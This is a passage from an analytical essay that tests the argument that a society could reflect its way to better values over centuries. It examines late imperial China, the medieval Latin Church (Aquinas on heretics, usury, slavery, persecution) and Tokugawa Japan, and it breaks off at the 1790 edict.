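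On Mackie's account, footbinding is weak evidence that Chinese people were incapable of moral reflection. Many of them had concluded, as most people do today, that the custom was wrong. A missionary reported in 1865 that families who opposed it still followed it to secure a proper marriage for their daughters. They lacked a way to act on their conclusion together. This is a problem for the long reflection as well, because a society could spend centuries debating, arrive at better values and go on living by the old ones.

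### How far a scholar could go

Orthodox scholars faced serious challengers, and what happened to them shows which parts of the teaching were open to argument.

Wang Yangming (1472–1528), an official and general, rejected Zhu Xi's account of how people learn what is right. As a young man, he and a friend tried to find the principle of bamboo by staring at it. The friend gave up after three days and Wang fell ill after seven. He came to believe that principle is in the mind itself, and that everyone has an innate knowledge of good and evil. This view gave less weight to scholarship and more to ordinary people. He and his followers opened schools for commoners on a larger scale than anyone before them. Many scholars accused him of heterodoxy. After his death the court condemned his teaching, but in 1584 the emperor gave him a place in the Temple of Confucius, the highest honour a scholar could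 receive.

Wang Yangming's case is the best evidence that the system could accept a challenge. But he mainly changed the account of how people know their duties, and left the duties themselves largely unchanged. His favourite example of innate knowledge was a child who naturally knows to be filial on seeing its father. Zhu Xi's commentaries remained the standard in the examinations.

Li Zhi (1527–1602) went further, denying that the judgements of Confucius should bind every later age. He argued that women were as capable of insight as men, and he praised a famous widow of the Han dynasty for choosing her own second husband. He gave up an official career, shaved his head like a monk and published essays under titles such as *A Book to Burn*. In 1602, after an official denounced him, the emperor had him arrested and ordered his books destroyed. He cut his throat in prison. Readers went on buying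 his books, but nobody in office took up his arguments about women.

Huang Zongxi (1610–1695), who had fought for the Ming against the Manchus, attacked the monarchy in *Waiting for the Dawn*, an inquiry into why the empire was so badly governed, which he finished in 1663. In antiquity, he wrote, the people had been the masters and the ruler their guest, but later emperors treated the empire as family property. He wanted a strong prime minister, and schools where scholars would openly judge government policy while the emperor sat among the students and listened. He also reversed a common Confucian preference by arguing that good laws must come before good men. Levenson considered the belief in rule by virtue one of the most conservative parts of the tradition, because people who blame bad government on bad character try to reform themselves and leave institutions alone. Few people read Huang's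 book until reformers reprinted it in the 1890s.

Other scholars turned from philosophy to evidential scholarship, which flourished in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They compared vocabulary, dates and quotations to find out what the ancient books had originally contained. Yan Ruoqu (1636–1704) used these methods to show that many chapters of the *Book of Documents*, one of the Five Classics, were late forgeries. One of them contained a passage on the human mind and the mind of the Way that Zhu Xi had treated as a central teaching of the ancient sages. Yan's work was a real examination of the orthodoxy, and it damaged the claim that the orthodoxy's teachings came from the sages.

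Officials began to question the curriculum in the mid-eighteenth century, and by the end of the century examiners had brought evidential scholarship into the policy questions in the last session of the examination. The court brought back poetry in 1756 and required all five classics in 1787. Elman thinks the Qianlong emperor recognised that periodic questioning from within was an important feature of the system. But the forged chapters stayed in the books that candidates memorised.

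Dai Zhen (1724–1777), the most admired evidential scholar of his time, used the same methods to make a moral argument. He claimed that Zhu Xi's followers had misread the word "principle" in the ancient texts. By opposing principle to human desire, he argued, they let people with power call their own opinions principle and use them against those below. When a superior, an elder or a person of rank wrongly blamed an inferior in the name of principle, he still seemed right, and the inferior seemed disobedient if he argued back. Dai wrote that people pity someone who dies under the law but not someone who dies under principle.

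Dai's criticism targeted what protected the hierarchy from argument, but he was not punished for it. Although he had repeatedly failed the highest examination, the emperor granted him the degree in 1775 while Dai was working on a great imperial library. His contemporaries praised his philology but mostly ignored his philosophy, and the old teaching survived without a serious answer to his criticism.

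These cases suggest that Chinese scholars could revise their theory of knowledge and correct their texts, sometimes with official approval, but had much less success when they questioned the authority of rulers, husbands and fathers. Li Zhi suffered for it, while Huang Zongxi and Dai Zhen found few listeners. Fear explains part of the difference, especially under the Qing, whose emperors prosecuted authors over their writings, but indifference seems to explain at least as much.

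### Emancipation without an argument

Between 1723 and 1730, the Yongzheng emperor freed several hereditary outcast groups from their legal restrictions. These groups included musician households in the north, the "fallen people" of Zhejiang, bondservants in the hills of Anhui and the boat people of the southern coast. This was an improvement by modern standards and by the standards of many Confucians who praised humaneness.

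The historian Pamela Crossley, whom MacAskill follows in an endnote, thinks Yongzheng was worried about the power of the nobility and wanted a single class of free subjects directly under himself. He does not seem to have been persuaded by moral criticism. An earlier ruler, Wang Mang, who seized the throne in the first century AD, had abolished slavery to weaken landowning families, and later dynasties attempted further reforms, but none of these measures lasted as a general ban. The Manchus had greatly increased slavery during their rise. By one count that Crossley reports, their registers soon after 1626 listed over two million slaves in a state with probably fewer than six million common people.

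Slavery remained legal in China until the last years of the Qing. Emancipating the outcast groups therefore improved values in practice, but it happened because of a ruler's interests, and another ruler could have reversed it. The change also reached the emancipated people slowly, since local families often went on treating them as inferiors.

### How secure were the scholars?

The first premise of the argument from history, that the society had centuries of relative security, is only partly true of China. The Mongols completed their conquest of the Song in 1279, a generation before the decree of 1313. Rebellions destroyed their dynasty in the 1350s and 1360s. The Manchus took Beijing in 1644 and needed almost forty years to subdue the rest of the country. The Taiping war of 1850 to 1864, which began with a religious movement led by a failed examination candidate, killed perhaps twenty million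 people or more.

Two long calm periods came between these disasters. The first ran from the early fifteenth century to the rebellions of the late 1620s, a little over two hundred years, and the second from the 1680s to the 1790s, a little over one hundred. Even the first is at the bottom end of Ord's "centuries (or more)", and nobody living in either period could have known that it would last.

Scholars in those periods had time, books and colleagues, and many had money, but they lacked the political safety that MacAskill and Ord imagine. The emperor had the last word on who received a post and which teachings were acceptable, and a scholar who lost his favour could lose his life. China is therefore evidence about what happens when people reflect under a watchful monarch, rather than when they are free to follow an argument anywhere.

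The orthodoxy also survived the disasters surprisingly well. The Manchus restored the examinations almost immediately after their conquest because they needed Chinese officials and wanted to avoid a reign as short as the Mongols'. The Taiping rebels, who rejected Confucianism for their own version of Christianity, held examinations too, on Christian texts. This makes it harder to argue that calm sustained the system. If anything, the most radical political criticism came from upheaval. Huang Zongxi wrote after watching his dynasty fall, and evidential scholars of his generation blamed the defeat partly on too much abstract speculation.

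### How much had changed by 1905?

The second premise, that central values stayed largely the same, holds up fairly well for doctrine. A candidate in 1900 still learned from Zhu Xi that the ranks of the family were part of the order of the world. The premise holds less well for law and common practice, which changed a lot, often for the worse. Parents gained more impunity, widows came under greater pressure to stay single, and footbinding spread from the elite to most of the population. The freeing of the outcast groups was an improvement. Religious life was more varied than the official curriculum. Buddhists and Daoists kept their temples, though the state excluded their clergy from office and feared unauthorised sects.

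A defender of the argument could reply that these changes strengthen the case against the long reflection, since it is worse for a society's values to drift towards greater cruelty over centuries of study than to stay the same. That reply has some force, but it concedes that the values changed. The question is then why so many changes followed status, population and the interests of rulers, and so few followed arguments.

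The end of the era supports the entrenchment reading, with some qualification. Japan's victory over China in the war of 1894 to 1895 convinced many officials that the old learning had failed. Men who had risen through the examinations began to ridicule them as unnatural. The court abolished the examinations in 1905. It also banned death by slow slicing that year, partly because foreign governments used such punishments as a reason to keep their citizens out of Chinese courts. The 1911 revolution ended the monarchy. Elman observes that Chinese scholars took two decades to dismantle what two dynasties had built over five hundred years.

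Military defeat made people read arguments that had long been available to scholars: Huang Zongxi's case against the monarchy for over two hundred years, and Dai Zhen's case against "principle" for more than a century. Scholars therefore did not argue their way out of the orthodoxy at leisure. But no foreign power imposed the abolition of the examinations, so this is not a simple case of an orthodoxy removed by conquest.

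Some Confucian values may have outlived the examinations. MacAskill notes that the World Values Survey, a large international study of attitudes, places China and South Korea in a "Confucian heritage" group with high scores for secular values. If those scores reflect the old teaching, the examinations were not the only thing that sustained it. He calls the survey evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because it covers few values and its results can change a lot between rounds. He also left research on how historical events shape present-day attitudes out of his book, after a review he had commissioned made him doubt that research's methods.

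## The medieval Latin Church, about 1050 to 1500

The Latin Church consisted of the Christians of western and central Europe who accepted the pope's authority and worshipped in Latin. They shared a doctrine but not a state, whereas in China one government both ruled the territory and set the curriculum. From about 1050, reforming popes claimed the right to judge bishops and kings, and they built up courts and a body of law to enforce that claim. Politics around them was rarely calm. Emperors fought popes over the appointment of bishops, and England and France were at war on and off from 1337 to 1453. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of the population between 1347 and 1351. From 1378 to 1417, two and then three men claimed to be pope at once.

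This era hardly meets the first premise of the argument from history if that premise requires peace. It fits better if the premise requires only a settled authority over teaching and a protected class of scholars. Masters and students at the universities counted as clergy, so Church courts tried them, and many lived on Church incomes. They could also leave. After guards killed several students in Paris in 1229, the masters stopped teaching and many moved away. The new university at Toulouse advertised that students there could hear lectures on books by Aristotle that the authorities had forbidden in Paris.

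### How scholars argued

Around 1120 the Paris teacher Peter Abelard collected seemingly contradictory passages from the Bible and the early Christian writers on 158 questions and left his students to reconcile them. Gratian, a teacher of law in Bologna, did something similar for Church law around 1140, but added his own solutions. His *Decretum* brought together nearly four thousand texts, many of them arranged around invented cases. In one, a noblewoman agrees to marry a nobleman's son, but an unfree man arrives under the son's name and she marries him. Gratian answers that a mistake about a spouse's identity or free status can void a marriage, but a mistake about wealth or character cannot. The specialists who wrote commentaries on Gratian are known as canonists.

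Universities turned this method into a public exercise, the disputation. A master announced a yes-or-no question. Members of the audience raised objections, and an advanced student, called a bachelor, replied to them. At a later session the master gave his own answer, called the determination, with his reasons and a reply to each objection. Around Christmas and Easter some masters also held open sessions where anybody could ask about anything.

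The exercise was in one respect more demanding than the Chinese examination essay, because somebody always had to argue the other side. A student could argue that God did not exist without being punished, because everyone understood that he was playing a part, but he could get into trouble for defending an unwelcome conclusion in earnest.

Scholars did change their minds on large questions. Church authorities in Paris banned lectures on Aristotle's natural philosophy in 1210 and 1215, yet by 1255 the university's arts faculty required students to study nearly all of his known works.

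### The condemnation of 1277

On 7 March 1277 Stephen Tempier, the bishop of Paris, forbade the teaching of 219 propositions discussed in the arts faculty. They concerned questions such as whether the world had always existed, whether all humans share one intellect, what God could not do, and whether the will is free. One claimed that no way of life is better than philosophy. Tempier threatened to excommunicate anyone who taught the propositions, or even listened to them, unless they came forward to him or the university's chancellor within seven days. Sixteen masters of theology helped him assess the list, but the theologian Giles of Rome, a contemporary, complained that some articles reflected "the obstinacy of a few" and not the masters' advice.

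Historians still disagree about whom Tempier had in mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277*. He blamed "some scholars of arts" without naming anyone. Roland Hissette searched the works of the two likeliest targets, Siger of Brabant and Boethius of Dacia, along with three anonymous texts, and could match only 79 of the propositions to them with any probability. Many of those quote or paraphrase Aristotle and other philosophers. Malcolm De Mowbray suggests that a good number of the propositions came from students in disputations, though Luca Bianchi contests this. If De Mowbray is right, the bishop was penalising people for arguments that the exercise required them to make.

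Tempier's list was one of about sixteen that the university produced in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. Bachelors of theology swore not to maintain anything in favour of the condemned articles. Peter of Auvergne wrote two sets of questions on the same book by Aristotle, and in the set he wrote after 1277 he took a different view on whether the world is eternal. Nobody can now tell whether an argument persuaded him or the bishop frightened him, and the same doubt applies to changes of view in any reflective institution that punishes some answers.

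The censorship was not permanent, however, and its effects were not all bad. Some of the articles probably touched on the teaching of Thomas Aquinas, who died in 1274. After the pope made Aquinas a saint in 1323, a later bishop of Paris withdrew the condemnation as far as it concerned him. The physicist and historian Pierre Duhem thought that Tempier had started modern science by freeing Christian scholars from Aristotle, but historians of science no longer accept that claim in its original form.

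Only a few of the articles on Tempier's list dealt with Christian morality, and the rest were mostly about God, the heavens and the soul. Fear of the list therefore cannot explain why scholars went on accepting slavery or the execution of heretics. They reached the conclusions their Church wanted on those subjects by arguments they seem to have found convincing.

### Aquinas on whether to tolerate heretics

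Aquinas, a Dominican friar who taught in Paris, discussed heresy in his textbook, the *Summa Theologiae*. New Advent's *Question 11. Heresy* gives the passage in English. Aquinas defined a heretic as someone who professes Christianity but corrupts its teaching by choosing his own opinions over it. He did not count Jews and pagans as heretics, because they had never accepted the faith, and he held that nobody should force them to believe.

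He begins with three arguments for toleration based on the New Testament. Saint Paul asks Christians to correct their opponents gently in case they repent, which a dead heretic cannot do. Paul also writes that there must be heresies, so that it becomes clear who is faithful. In a parable of Jesus, a farmer tells his servants to let the weeds among his wheat grow until the harvest. If the weeds are heretics, Christians should leave them alone until the end of the world.

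On the other side he quotes Paul's advice to avoid a heretic after warning him twice. That verse recommends keeping away from heretics, which is a long way from killing them, so the determination has to supply the rest:

1. Rulers justly put to death people who forge money.
2. Money supports bodily life, whereas faith gives life to the soul, so it is a much graver matter to corrupt the faith than to forge money.
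3. A graver crime deserves at least as heavy a punishment.
4. So rulers may justly put convicted heretics to death.

Aquinas adds that the Church ought to be merciful, and so it warns a heretic twice. If he remains stubborn, the Church gives up hope of converting him and, to protect everyone else, excommunicates him and hands him to the secular court for execution. Aquinas quotes Jerome, who compared heresy to decayed flesh that must be cut off, and to a single spark that burned the whole earth because nobody put it out in time.

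He then answers the three objections. The two warnings satisfy Paul's demand for gentleness. Heresy may do some good by making believers search the scriptures more carefully, but heretics do not intend that good and should be judged by the harm they do intend. The farmer's order to leave the weeds alone applies only where pulling them up would damage the wheat.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise looked obvious in a society that executed forgers. But the comparison is weak because a forger knows that his coins are false, while a heretic usually thinks he is right. Aquinas had noticed something like this, since he agrees with Augustine that a person who holds a false opinion without obstinacy, and is ready to give it up, is not a heretic. But a sincere man who finds the Church's reasons unconvincing will look just as obstinate as an insincere one. Aquinas's answer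 about the weeds also assumes, without evidence, that rulers can kill heretics without harming the faithful.

He argues that people who return to heresy after repenting may receive the sacrament of penance if they repent again, but must still die. God can see whether the second repentance is sincere, he writes, but the Church cannot, so it presumes that it is not. One could as easily infer from the same ignorance that nobody should kill them. He cites *Ad abolendam*, a decree of 1184 in which Pope Lucius III ordered the clergy to leave relapsed heretics to the secular courts, and so uses the law as evidence in an argument about whether the law is right.

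Wazo, the bishop of Liège, had relied on the opposite reading of the parable in the 1040s, when he advised a fellow bishop against killing heretics. By the fifteenth century, disputing the matter in earnest had become dangerous. The Council of Constance condemned the Prague university master Jan Hus in 1415, and the secular authorities burned him the same day. The council listed among his errors the claim that scholars who would hand stubborn offenders to the secular power resemble the priests who handed over Christ. McGrade (1999) contrasts Aquinas's world with the present-day liberal West, where some people treat heresy almost as a virtue.

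### Marriage by consent and its possible side effects

Scholars changed the law of marriage more successfully. In most of early medieval Europe, families arranged marriages and property changed hands between them. Gratian taught that a couple's consent began a marriage and intercourse completed it. Peter Lombard, a Paris theologian, replied that consent in the present tense ("I take you as my wife") was enough, partly because Mary and Joseph would otherwise not have been married. Pope Alexander III (1159–1181) largely adopted Lombard's view. A girl of twelve and a boy of fourteen could now marry without a priest, witnesses, or the permission of their parents or lord. Gratian had required the owner's consent for slaves to marry, but Pope Adrian IV dropped that condition in the 1150s.

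Church courts annulled marriages where they found that a family had used serious threats. The rule that marriage required consent also led to many disputes in which one person remembered a promise and the other did not. It formally gave women as much say as men in choosing a spouse, though a wife still had to obey her husband, and a girl of twelve could not easily defy her father.

Some social scientists think the Church's rules on marriage had much larger effects. In 2019 Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues argued in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* that these rules dissolved the clans and extended families of western Europe. The Church banned marriage between cousins, eventually including sixth cousins, and opposed polygamy, adoption and some remarriage. On this theory, people then had to deal more with strangers, and over generations they became more individualistic,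 less conformist and more trusting of outsiders.

The researchers tested this at three levels, using 24 psychological measures drawn from surveys, experiments and behaviour such as blood donation.

- *Countries.* They counted how many centuries each country had spent under the medieval Western Church, adjusting for migration after 1500. The correlation with a combined scale of individualism and impartiality was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match. An extra 500 years went with a shift of between 0.80 and 1.15 standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely scores are spread) on four of the measures, including creativity and trust in outsiders.
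- *Regions.* They compared people in 440 European regions with others in the same country. An extra century under the Church went with a change of only one or two hundredths of a standard deviation, though the spread here is between individuals, who differ more than national averages do.
- *Children of immigrants.* Among people born in the same European country, those whose mothers came from places with an extra thousand years under the Church differed by 16 to 29 per cent of a standard deviation in the expected direction.

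The researchers who reported these links warn that, without a natural experiment, the links cannot firmly establish causes. The most damaging criticism concerns the first step, from Church rules to weaker kinship. Neighbouring countries resemble one another partly because they share ancestors, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. In *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, Passmore and Watts used a family tree of languages to adjust for this. An extra century under the Church was associated with a drop in the strength of kinship ties of 0.23 standard deviations before the adjustment and 0.06 after it. They add that the Church may have been following a change already under way, since monogamy, for example, was probably common in Europe long before.

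Three historians of kinship, writing for the American Historical Association (2020), object that no early medieval Church was powerful enough to impose such rules. Great families routinely ignored them, and almost no evidence survives about anyone else. Cousin marriage was also very common in Europe between 1750 and 1850, long after the supposed transformation.

If Schulz and colleagues are right, even in part, the values of western Europeans changed a great deal under a stable religious authority, which counts against the second premise of the argument from history. But the clergy were worried about incest, and nobody in the medieval Church was trying to make people more individualistic. It is also unclear whether the change was all for the better. In a symposium on a book by Joseph Henrich, one of Schulz's colleagues, the anthropologist Agustín Fuentes complains that the book hardly mentions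 slavery or colonialism, and asks whether the same psychology helped to bring them about (published with Henrich 2022, *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data*).

### Lending at interest

The clearest case of scholars revising a moral rule by argument concerns usury, which then meant any profit on a loan. From at least 1150 to 1550, popes, councils and theologians taught that a lender who sought or even hoped for more than he had lent committed a mortal sin. In *Development in Moral Doctrine* (1993), John T. Noonan, an American judge and historian of Church law, stresses how seriously they took this. He points out that in the early fourteenth century the Council of Vienne ordered that anyone who stubbornly maintained that usury was no sin be punished as a heretic.

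Aquinas gave the best-known philosophical argument against charging interest. A house is still there after a tenant has lived in it, so its owner can charge for its use and also take it back. But people use wine by drinking it and money by spending it. Aquinas concluded that a lender hands over the money and its use together, so charging for the use as well is selling the same thing twice.

Merchants' dealings kept testing the ban on usury. Suppose a man lends 100 florins, the borrower repays late, and the lender has to borrow elsewhere at a cost. Most scholars let him recover the loss. Suppose instead that he could have made ten florins by investing the money in a cloth venture. Aquinas refused him the ten, since a man cannot sell a profit he does not yet have and may never get. The canonist Hostiensis, who died in 1271, allowed it to a merchant who normally traded with his money and had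 lent it out of kindness, and later writers gradually widened the exception. Partners who shared the risk of a business could share its profits. From the 1460s Franciscan friars set up charitable pawnshops that charged a small fee. Rival friars attacked the fee as usury, but a Church council approved it in 1515.

Noonan observes that the rule still stands if read narrowly, because a lender needs a just title to any profit. But everybody now assumes he has one. The wording stayed the same while the interpretation changed, and much of that change responded to argument, since scholars on both sides kept their posts and drew finer distinctions when their opponents found counterexamples. Change was also easy here because bankers, princes and popes all needed credit, and few powerful people had any interest in enforcing the rule strictly.

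### Rights of the poor, and the persistence of slavery

Canonists also developed the idea of natural rights, which later became central to liberal thought. The historian Brian Tierney, in *The Idea of Natural Rights* (1997), traces it to twelfth-century commentaries on Gratian. Older writers had mostly used *ius naturale* to mean an objective natural law, but some canonists began to use it for a power or freedom that belongs to each person. Earlier authorities had excused a starving man who took bread from someone with more than enough, or had given him a light penance. By about 1200 several canonists held that he had taken only what was his by natural right. Some added that the poor could complain to the bishop, who could compel the rich man to give. In the mid-thirteenth century Pope Innocent IV, himself a canonist, argued that non-Christians could rightfully own property and govern themselves.

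Tierney argued against an influential view that the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham broke with earlier thought by inventing individual rights. If Tierney's dates are right, a new moral concept grew out of patient commentary on old texts, which is roughly what advocates of a long reflection hope for. But the same commentators did not conclude that a person has a natural right not to be owned.

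Slavery nevertheless declined in north-western Europe. In England about one in ten of the people recorded in the Domesday survey of 1086 were slaves. By about 1200 there were almost none, though a large part of the population were serfs, bound to their lord's land. A Church council at Westminster in 1102 forbade people to sell men like animals, but most historians attribute the decline more to landlords, who found it cheaper to give workers a plot and demand labour from them than to feed them all year. The Church was sometimes slow to free its own slaves, because its law forbade bishops to give away Church property.

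The slave trade continued around the Mediterranean. Genoese and Venetian merchants bought people at Black Sea ports, and after the Black Death Florence allowed its citizens to import slaves who were not Christian by birth. Most were women, who worked in private houses. Antoninus, who became archbishop of Florence in 1446, was among the most respected moral theologians of his century. Noonan records that he followed Aquinas in accepting the civil law under which a slave woman's children were born slaves.

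Popes were inconsistent on slavery. In 1435 Eugene IV ordered slaveholders to free the Canary Islanders they had seized, but in 1452 Nicholas V gave the king of Portugal permission to reduce Muslims and pagans to perpetual slavery. Aquinas, Antoninus and other theologians generally agreed that slavery was not part of the original natural order, but they treated it as a consequence of sin or of the customs of war and went on to ask how masters should behave. It is hard to say that the Church kept accepting slavery after real examination, because nobody expected the slaves' side to win any disputation and no slave took part.

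### The growth of persecution

In some ways, the Church became crueller as it became more learned. In 1022 King Robert II of France had a group of clergy burned at Orléans, the first executions for heresy in western Europe for several centuries. The papal decree *Ad abolendam* followed in 1184, a crusade against heretics in southern France in 1209, and papal inquisitors in the 1230s. In 1252 Innocent IV, who also defended the property of non-Christians, authorised officials to torture suspected heretics.

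The treatment of Jews worsened in a similar way. Crusaders massacred Jewish communities in the Rhineland in 1096, often against the wishes of the local bishops. In 1215 a council in Rome required Jews to wear distinctive clothing. In Paris in 1240, rabbis defended the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and commentary, in a formal disputation with scholars. The judges had the power to destroy the books, and about two years later officials burned cartloads of copies. When a papal legate confirmed the condemnation of the Talmud in 1248, Albert the Great, who taught Aquinas, was among the scholars who supported him. Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290, and Ferdinand and Isabella expelled them from Spain in 1492.

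R. I. Moore, in *The Formation of a Persecuting Society* (1987), argues that these attacks were part of the same development, along with harsher treatment of lepers and of men who had sex with men. He thinks western Europeans became persecutors between about 950 and 1250, though their victims had not become more dangerous. The initiative came mainly from a new class of literate officials serving kings and bishops. Jews competed with them as educated advisers and administrators, and popular preachers challenged their religious authority. By defining enemies and holding trials, the officials extended the power of the institutions that employed them.

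Other historians think that Moore gives ordinary people too small a part. David Nirenberg, who studied violence against minorities in fourteenth-century France and Aragon, rejects the picture of steadily growing intolerance. He found that attacks followed local quarrels, and that some were ritual displays that helped communities keep living side by side. But if Moore is even partly right, his account is more troubling for the long reflection than anything in the Chinese record, because university-trained people in Europe drew up the categories, ran the courts and wrote the justifications, while learned men in China mostly failed to stop a harsh custom.

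### The later reversals

In 1500 the Church still accepted slavery and the coercion of heretics. In 1517 Martin Luther, a university professor, proposed ninety-five theses for disputation. Three years later Pope Leo X condemned a list of Luther's teachings, including the claim that burning heretics is against the will of the Holy Spirit. Luther survived because a German prince protected him, and western Europe lost its religious unity. Leaving the Church did not in itself make people tolerant. In 1553 the Protestant city of Geneva burned Michael Servetus for denying the Trinity.

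Noonan's dates are evidence against the view that long study led the Church to its present position on slavery. Pope Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade in 1839, more than thirty years after Britain had banned it. In 1866, a year after the United States abolished slavery, a Vatican office ruled that buying and selling slaves was not contrary to natural law. Pope Leo XIII condemned slavery in 1888, the year in which Brazil became the last country in the Americas to end it. The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops from 1962 to 1965, condemned it again. Noonan writes that until abolition had happened, the Church was "mute on the institution" or endorsed it.

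The bishops reversed the teaching on religious liberty in December 1965, when they approved a declaration that every person has a right to religious freedom. By then Catholic states had long stopped executing heretics, and theologians had accepted toleration as a lesser evil where peace required it. But the Church's ideal was still, in principle, a state that enforced the true faith. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre told the council that the declaration's doctrine came from "Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau" and that earlier popes had condemned it.

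Noonan, by contrast, finds that in each case the Church replaced one principle with another that was already part of Christian teaching. Against slavery, it could appeal to Paul's statement that in Christ there is neither slave nor free, and against coercion, to the old rule that faith must be free. *Development or Reversal?*, a review in First Things of his later book on the subject, summarizes his thesis as the claim that social change allowed Christians to overcome a moral blindness.

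The evidence on slavery supports this summary fairly well, because the arguments had been available for eighteen centuries and the Church acted on them only after others had abolished it. The evidence on religious liberty is more mixed. The American Jesuit John Courtney Murray spent years arguing from Catholic sources that the state has no competence to judge religious truth. His superiors made him stop publishing on the question in the 1950s, but he went on to help draft the declaration, which the bishops passed by 2,308 votes to 70. Murray did persuade people with arguments in learned journals, much as a medieval master might have. But he also lived in a country where Catholics had flourished under a constitution that gave no church official status, and he was writing shortly after the defeat of Nazism. An Italian theologian of 1300 could have found the same texts, but had never seen a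 state in which people of different faiths lived peacefully as equals.

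## Tokugawa Japan, 1603 to 1868

Tokugawa Japan came closest of the three eras to the calm that Ord and MacAskill imagine. The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, took power in 1603 after more than a century of civil war. They destroyed their last rivals at Osaka in 1615 and crushed a rebellion of mostly Christian peasants at Shimabara in 1638. For more than two hundred years after that, Japan had no major war at home or abroad.

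Larks remarked that he knew of no great advance Japan made during its seclusion. Whether he is right depends on how closed the country was and on what its people did during that time.

### A closed country with several open doors

The shogun ruled about a quarter of Japan directly. Some 260 lords, the daimyo, governed the rest as domains, each with its own laws and officials and often its own school. The daimyo had to spend part of their time in Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Birth placed most other people among the samurai, farmers, artisans or merchants, with outcast groups below them all. Peace turned the samurai into clerks who lived on fixed rice stipends. Many of them fell into debt to merchants, who officially ranked last of the four.

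In the 1630s the shogunate, the shogun's government, forbade Japanese people to leave the country on pain of death. It also expelled the Portuguese because it suspected Catholic missionaries of preparing the way for conquest. Every household had to register with a Buddhist temple, which certified that its members were not Christians. In parts of the south-west, officials made people tread on an image of Christ or Mary every year. *Worlds Collide* (Greenlee 2020), a study of how Tokugawa lawmakers justified their laws, describes how a law of 1665 extended this suspicion to new teachings in general by forbidding temples to introduce new rites or preach strange doctrines. But officials enforced the rule unevenly. They accepted a new Zen school that had arrived from China in 1654, and pilgrimage sites went on mixing the teachings of different sects.

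Historians call the restrictions on foreign contact *sakoku*, or "closed country", but the restrictions stopped missionaries and Japanese travellers much more effectively than they stopped ideas. An interpreter coined the word only in 1801, while translating an essay by a German doctor who had worked for the Dutch. Dutch and Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki throughout the period, and three domains handled relations with Korea, the Ryukyu islands and the Ainu people of the north. The shogunate also collected foreign news through regular reports from the Dutch (Paramore 2012, *The Nationalization of Confucianism*). Chinese books kept arriving, and in 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the ban on Western books, except those about Christianity.

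People also used the peace to make advances in mathematics, commerce and medicine. The mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants in 1683, at about the same time as Leibniz in Germany. Osaka merchants ran an officially approved rice futures market from 1730. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour from a patient under general anaesthetic, four decades before Western surgeons began using ether. Hanaoka had studied both Chinese medicine and European surgery, so his success owed as much to the foreign knowledge that reached Japan despite its seclusion as to the seclusion itself.

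These examples refute the remark as Larks phrased it. They do not settle the worry behind it, because a society can be good at surgery and finance and still learn nothing about how people should treat one another.

### Confucians without an official creed

According to Paramore, Confucianism was mainly a private pursuit until the 1790s, and scholars influenced the government from outside. This differs from the common picture, in which the first shogun, Ieyasu, adopted Zhu Xi's Confucianism as the ideology of his new state. Ieyasu had a Buddhist monk draft some of his most important laws, and the central state, unlike China's, had no Confucian examinations. The Hayashi family, who taught Zhu Xi's doctrines, served the shoguns as scholars and ran a school in Edo, but most Confucians made their living by teaching anyone who would pay.

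This left room for serious disagreement. Itō Jinsai (1627–1705), a merchant's son, opened a private school in Kyoto in 1662 and taught that Zhu Xi had misread Confucius. He thought virtue was love in dealings with other people, and warned that those who judge everything by principle become harsh. Dai Zhen made a very similar criticism in China about a century later. Jinsai's school drew students from all over Japan, and his descendants ran it for about two hundred years.

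Zhu Xi's followers held that social ranks were part of the order of nature, but Ogyū Sorai (1666–1728) held that ancient kings had invented rites, laws and institutions to bring peace to their people. The political theorist Maruyama Masao later saw Sorai as a forerunner of modern political thought, because a social order made by people can be remade by others. Sorai himself drew no liberal conclusion. He advised the shogun Yoshimune to send the samurai back to the land and to control people's movements more strictly. Paramore notes that Sorai's followers defended rule by hereditary lords because Confucius had praised the same system in ancient China. Sorai considered the Chinese method of government, by officials chosen through examinations, "loveless".

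Scholars also argued about a current political case. In 1701 the lord of Akō attacked a court official in the shogun's castle, and the shogun ordered him to kill himself. His former retainers murdered the official in revenge and were also ordered to kill themselves. Muro Kyūsō praised their loyalty. Satō Naokata replied that they had in effect attacked the shogun. Sorai's school objected that they had waited too long for proper revenge. Greenlee finds only one participant, Dazai Shundai, who directly questioned whether the shogun had acted morally, and he wrote some thirty years later. The others disagreed about which loyalty came first, but took for granted that a good man would die out of loyalty.

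Merchants in Osaka founded their own academy, the Kaitokudō, in 1724. A 1758 school rule required students to treat one another as equals whatever their birth or wealth. Tominaga Nakamoto, the son of one of the founders, argued in 1745 that the Buddhist scriptures could not all be the Buddha's words, because rival schools had kept adding new layers to outdo one another. Yamagata Bantō, who studied at the academy and managed a merchant house, denied that gods and spirits existed. Nakai Chikuzan, a head of the academy, corresponded with the shogunate's chief councillor and suggested ranking the daimyo by solvency instead of loyalty.

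The most radical critic was Andō Shōeki (1703–1762), a doctor in Hachinohe, in the far north-east, where harvests often failed. He held that everyone had once farmed and there had been no rulers, until sages such as Confucius and the Buddha invented teachings that let idle people live off those who worked. He wrote the characters for "man" and "woman" together and read them as a single word for a human being, because he thought neither was complete alone. He printed a milder version of his work in 1753 and shared the rest with a small circle of pupils. A scholar rediscovered the main manuscript in 1899. His attack on hierarchy therefore had almost no part in the debates of the period.

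Shōeki had reason to be careful. In the 1660s the shogunate banished Yamaga Sokō, a samurai scholar who had published an attack on Zhu Xi's learning. It also forced Kumazawa Banzan out of a provincial lord's service and later confined him. The shogunate had no official creed in those years, but a powerful minister with strong opinions could still have an author punished.

### The edict of 1790

In 1783 a volcanic eruption and cold weather began a series of disastrous harvests. Rice yields fell to about half of normal for three years, and some northern villages lost up to half their people to death or flight. Rioters attacked rice merchants in Edo in 1787. That year Matsudaira Sadanobu, a grandson of Yoshimune, became the shogunate's chief councillor, with a mandate to restore order. His reforms included what historians call the Kansei Prohibition of Heterodoxy.

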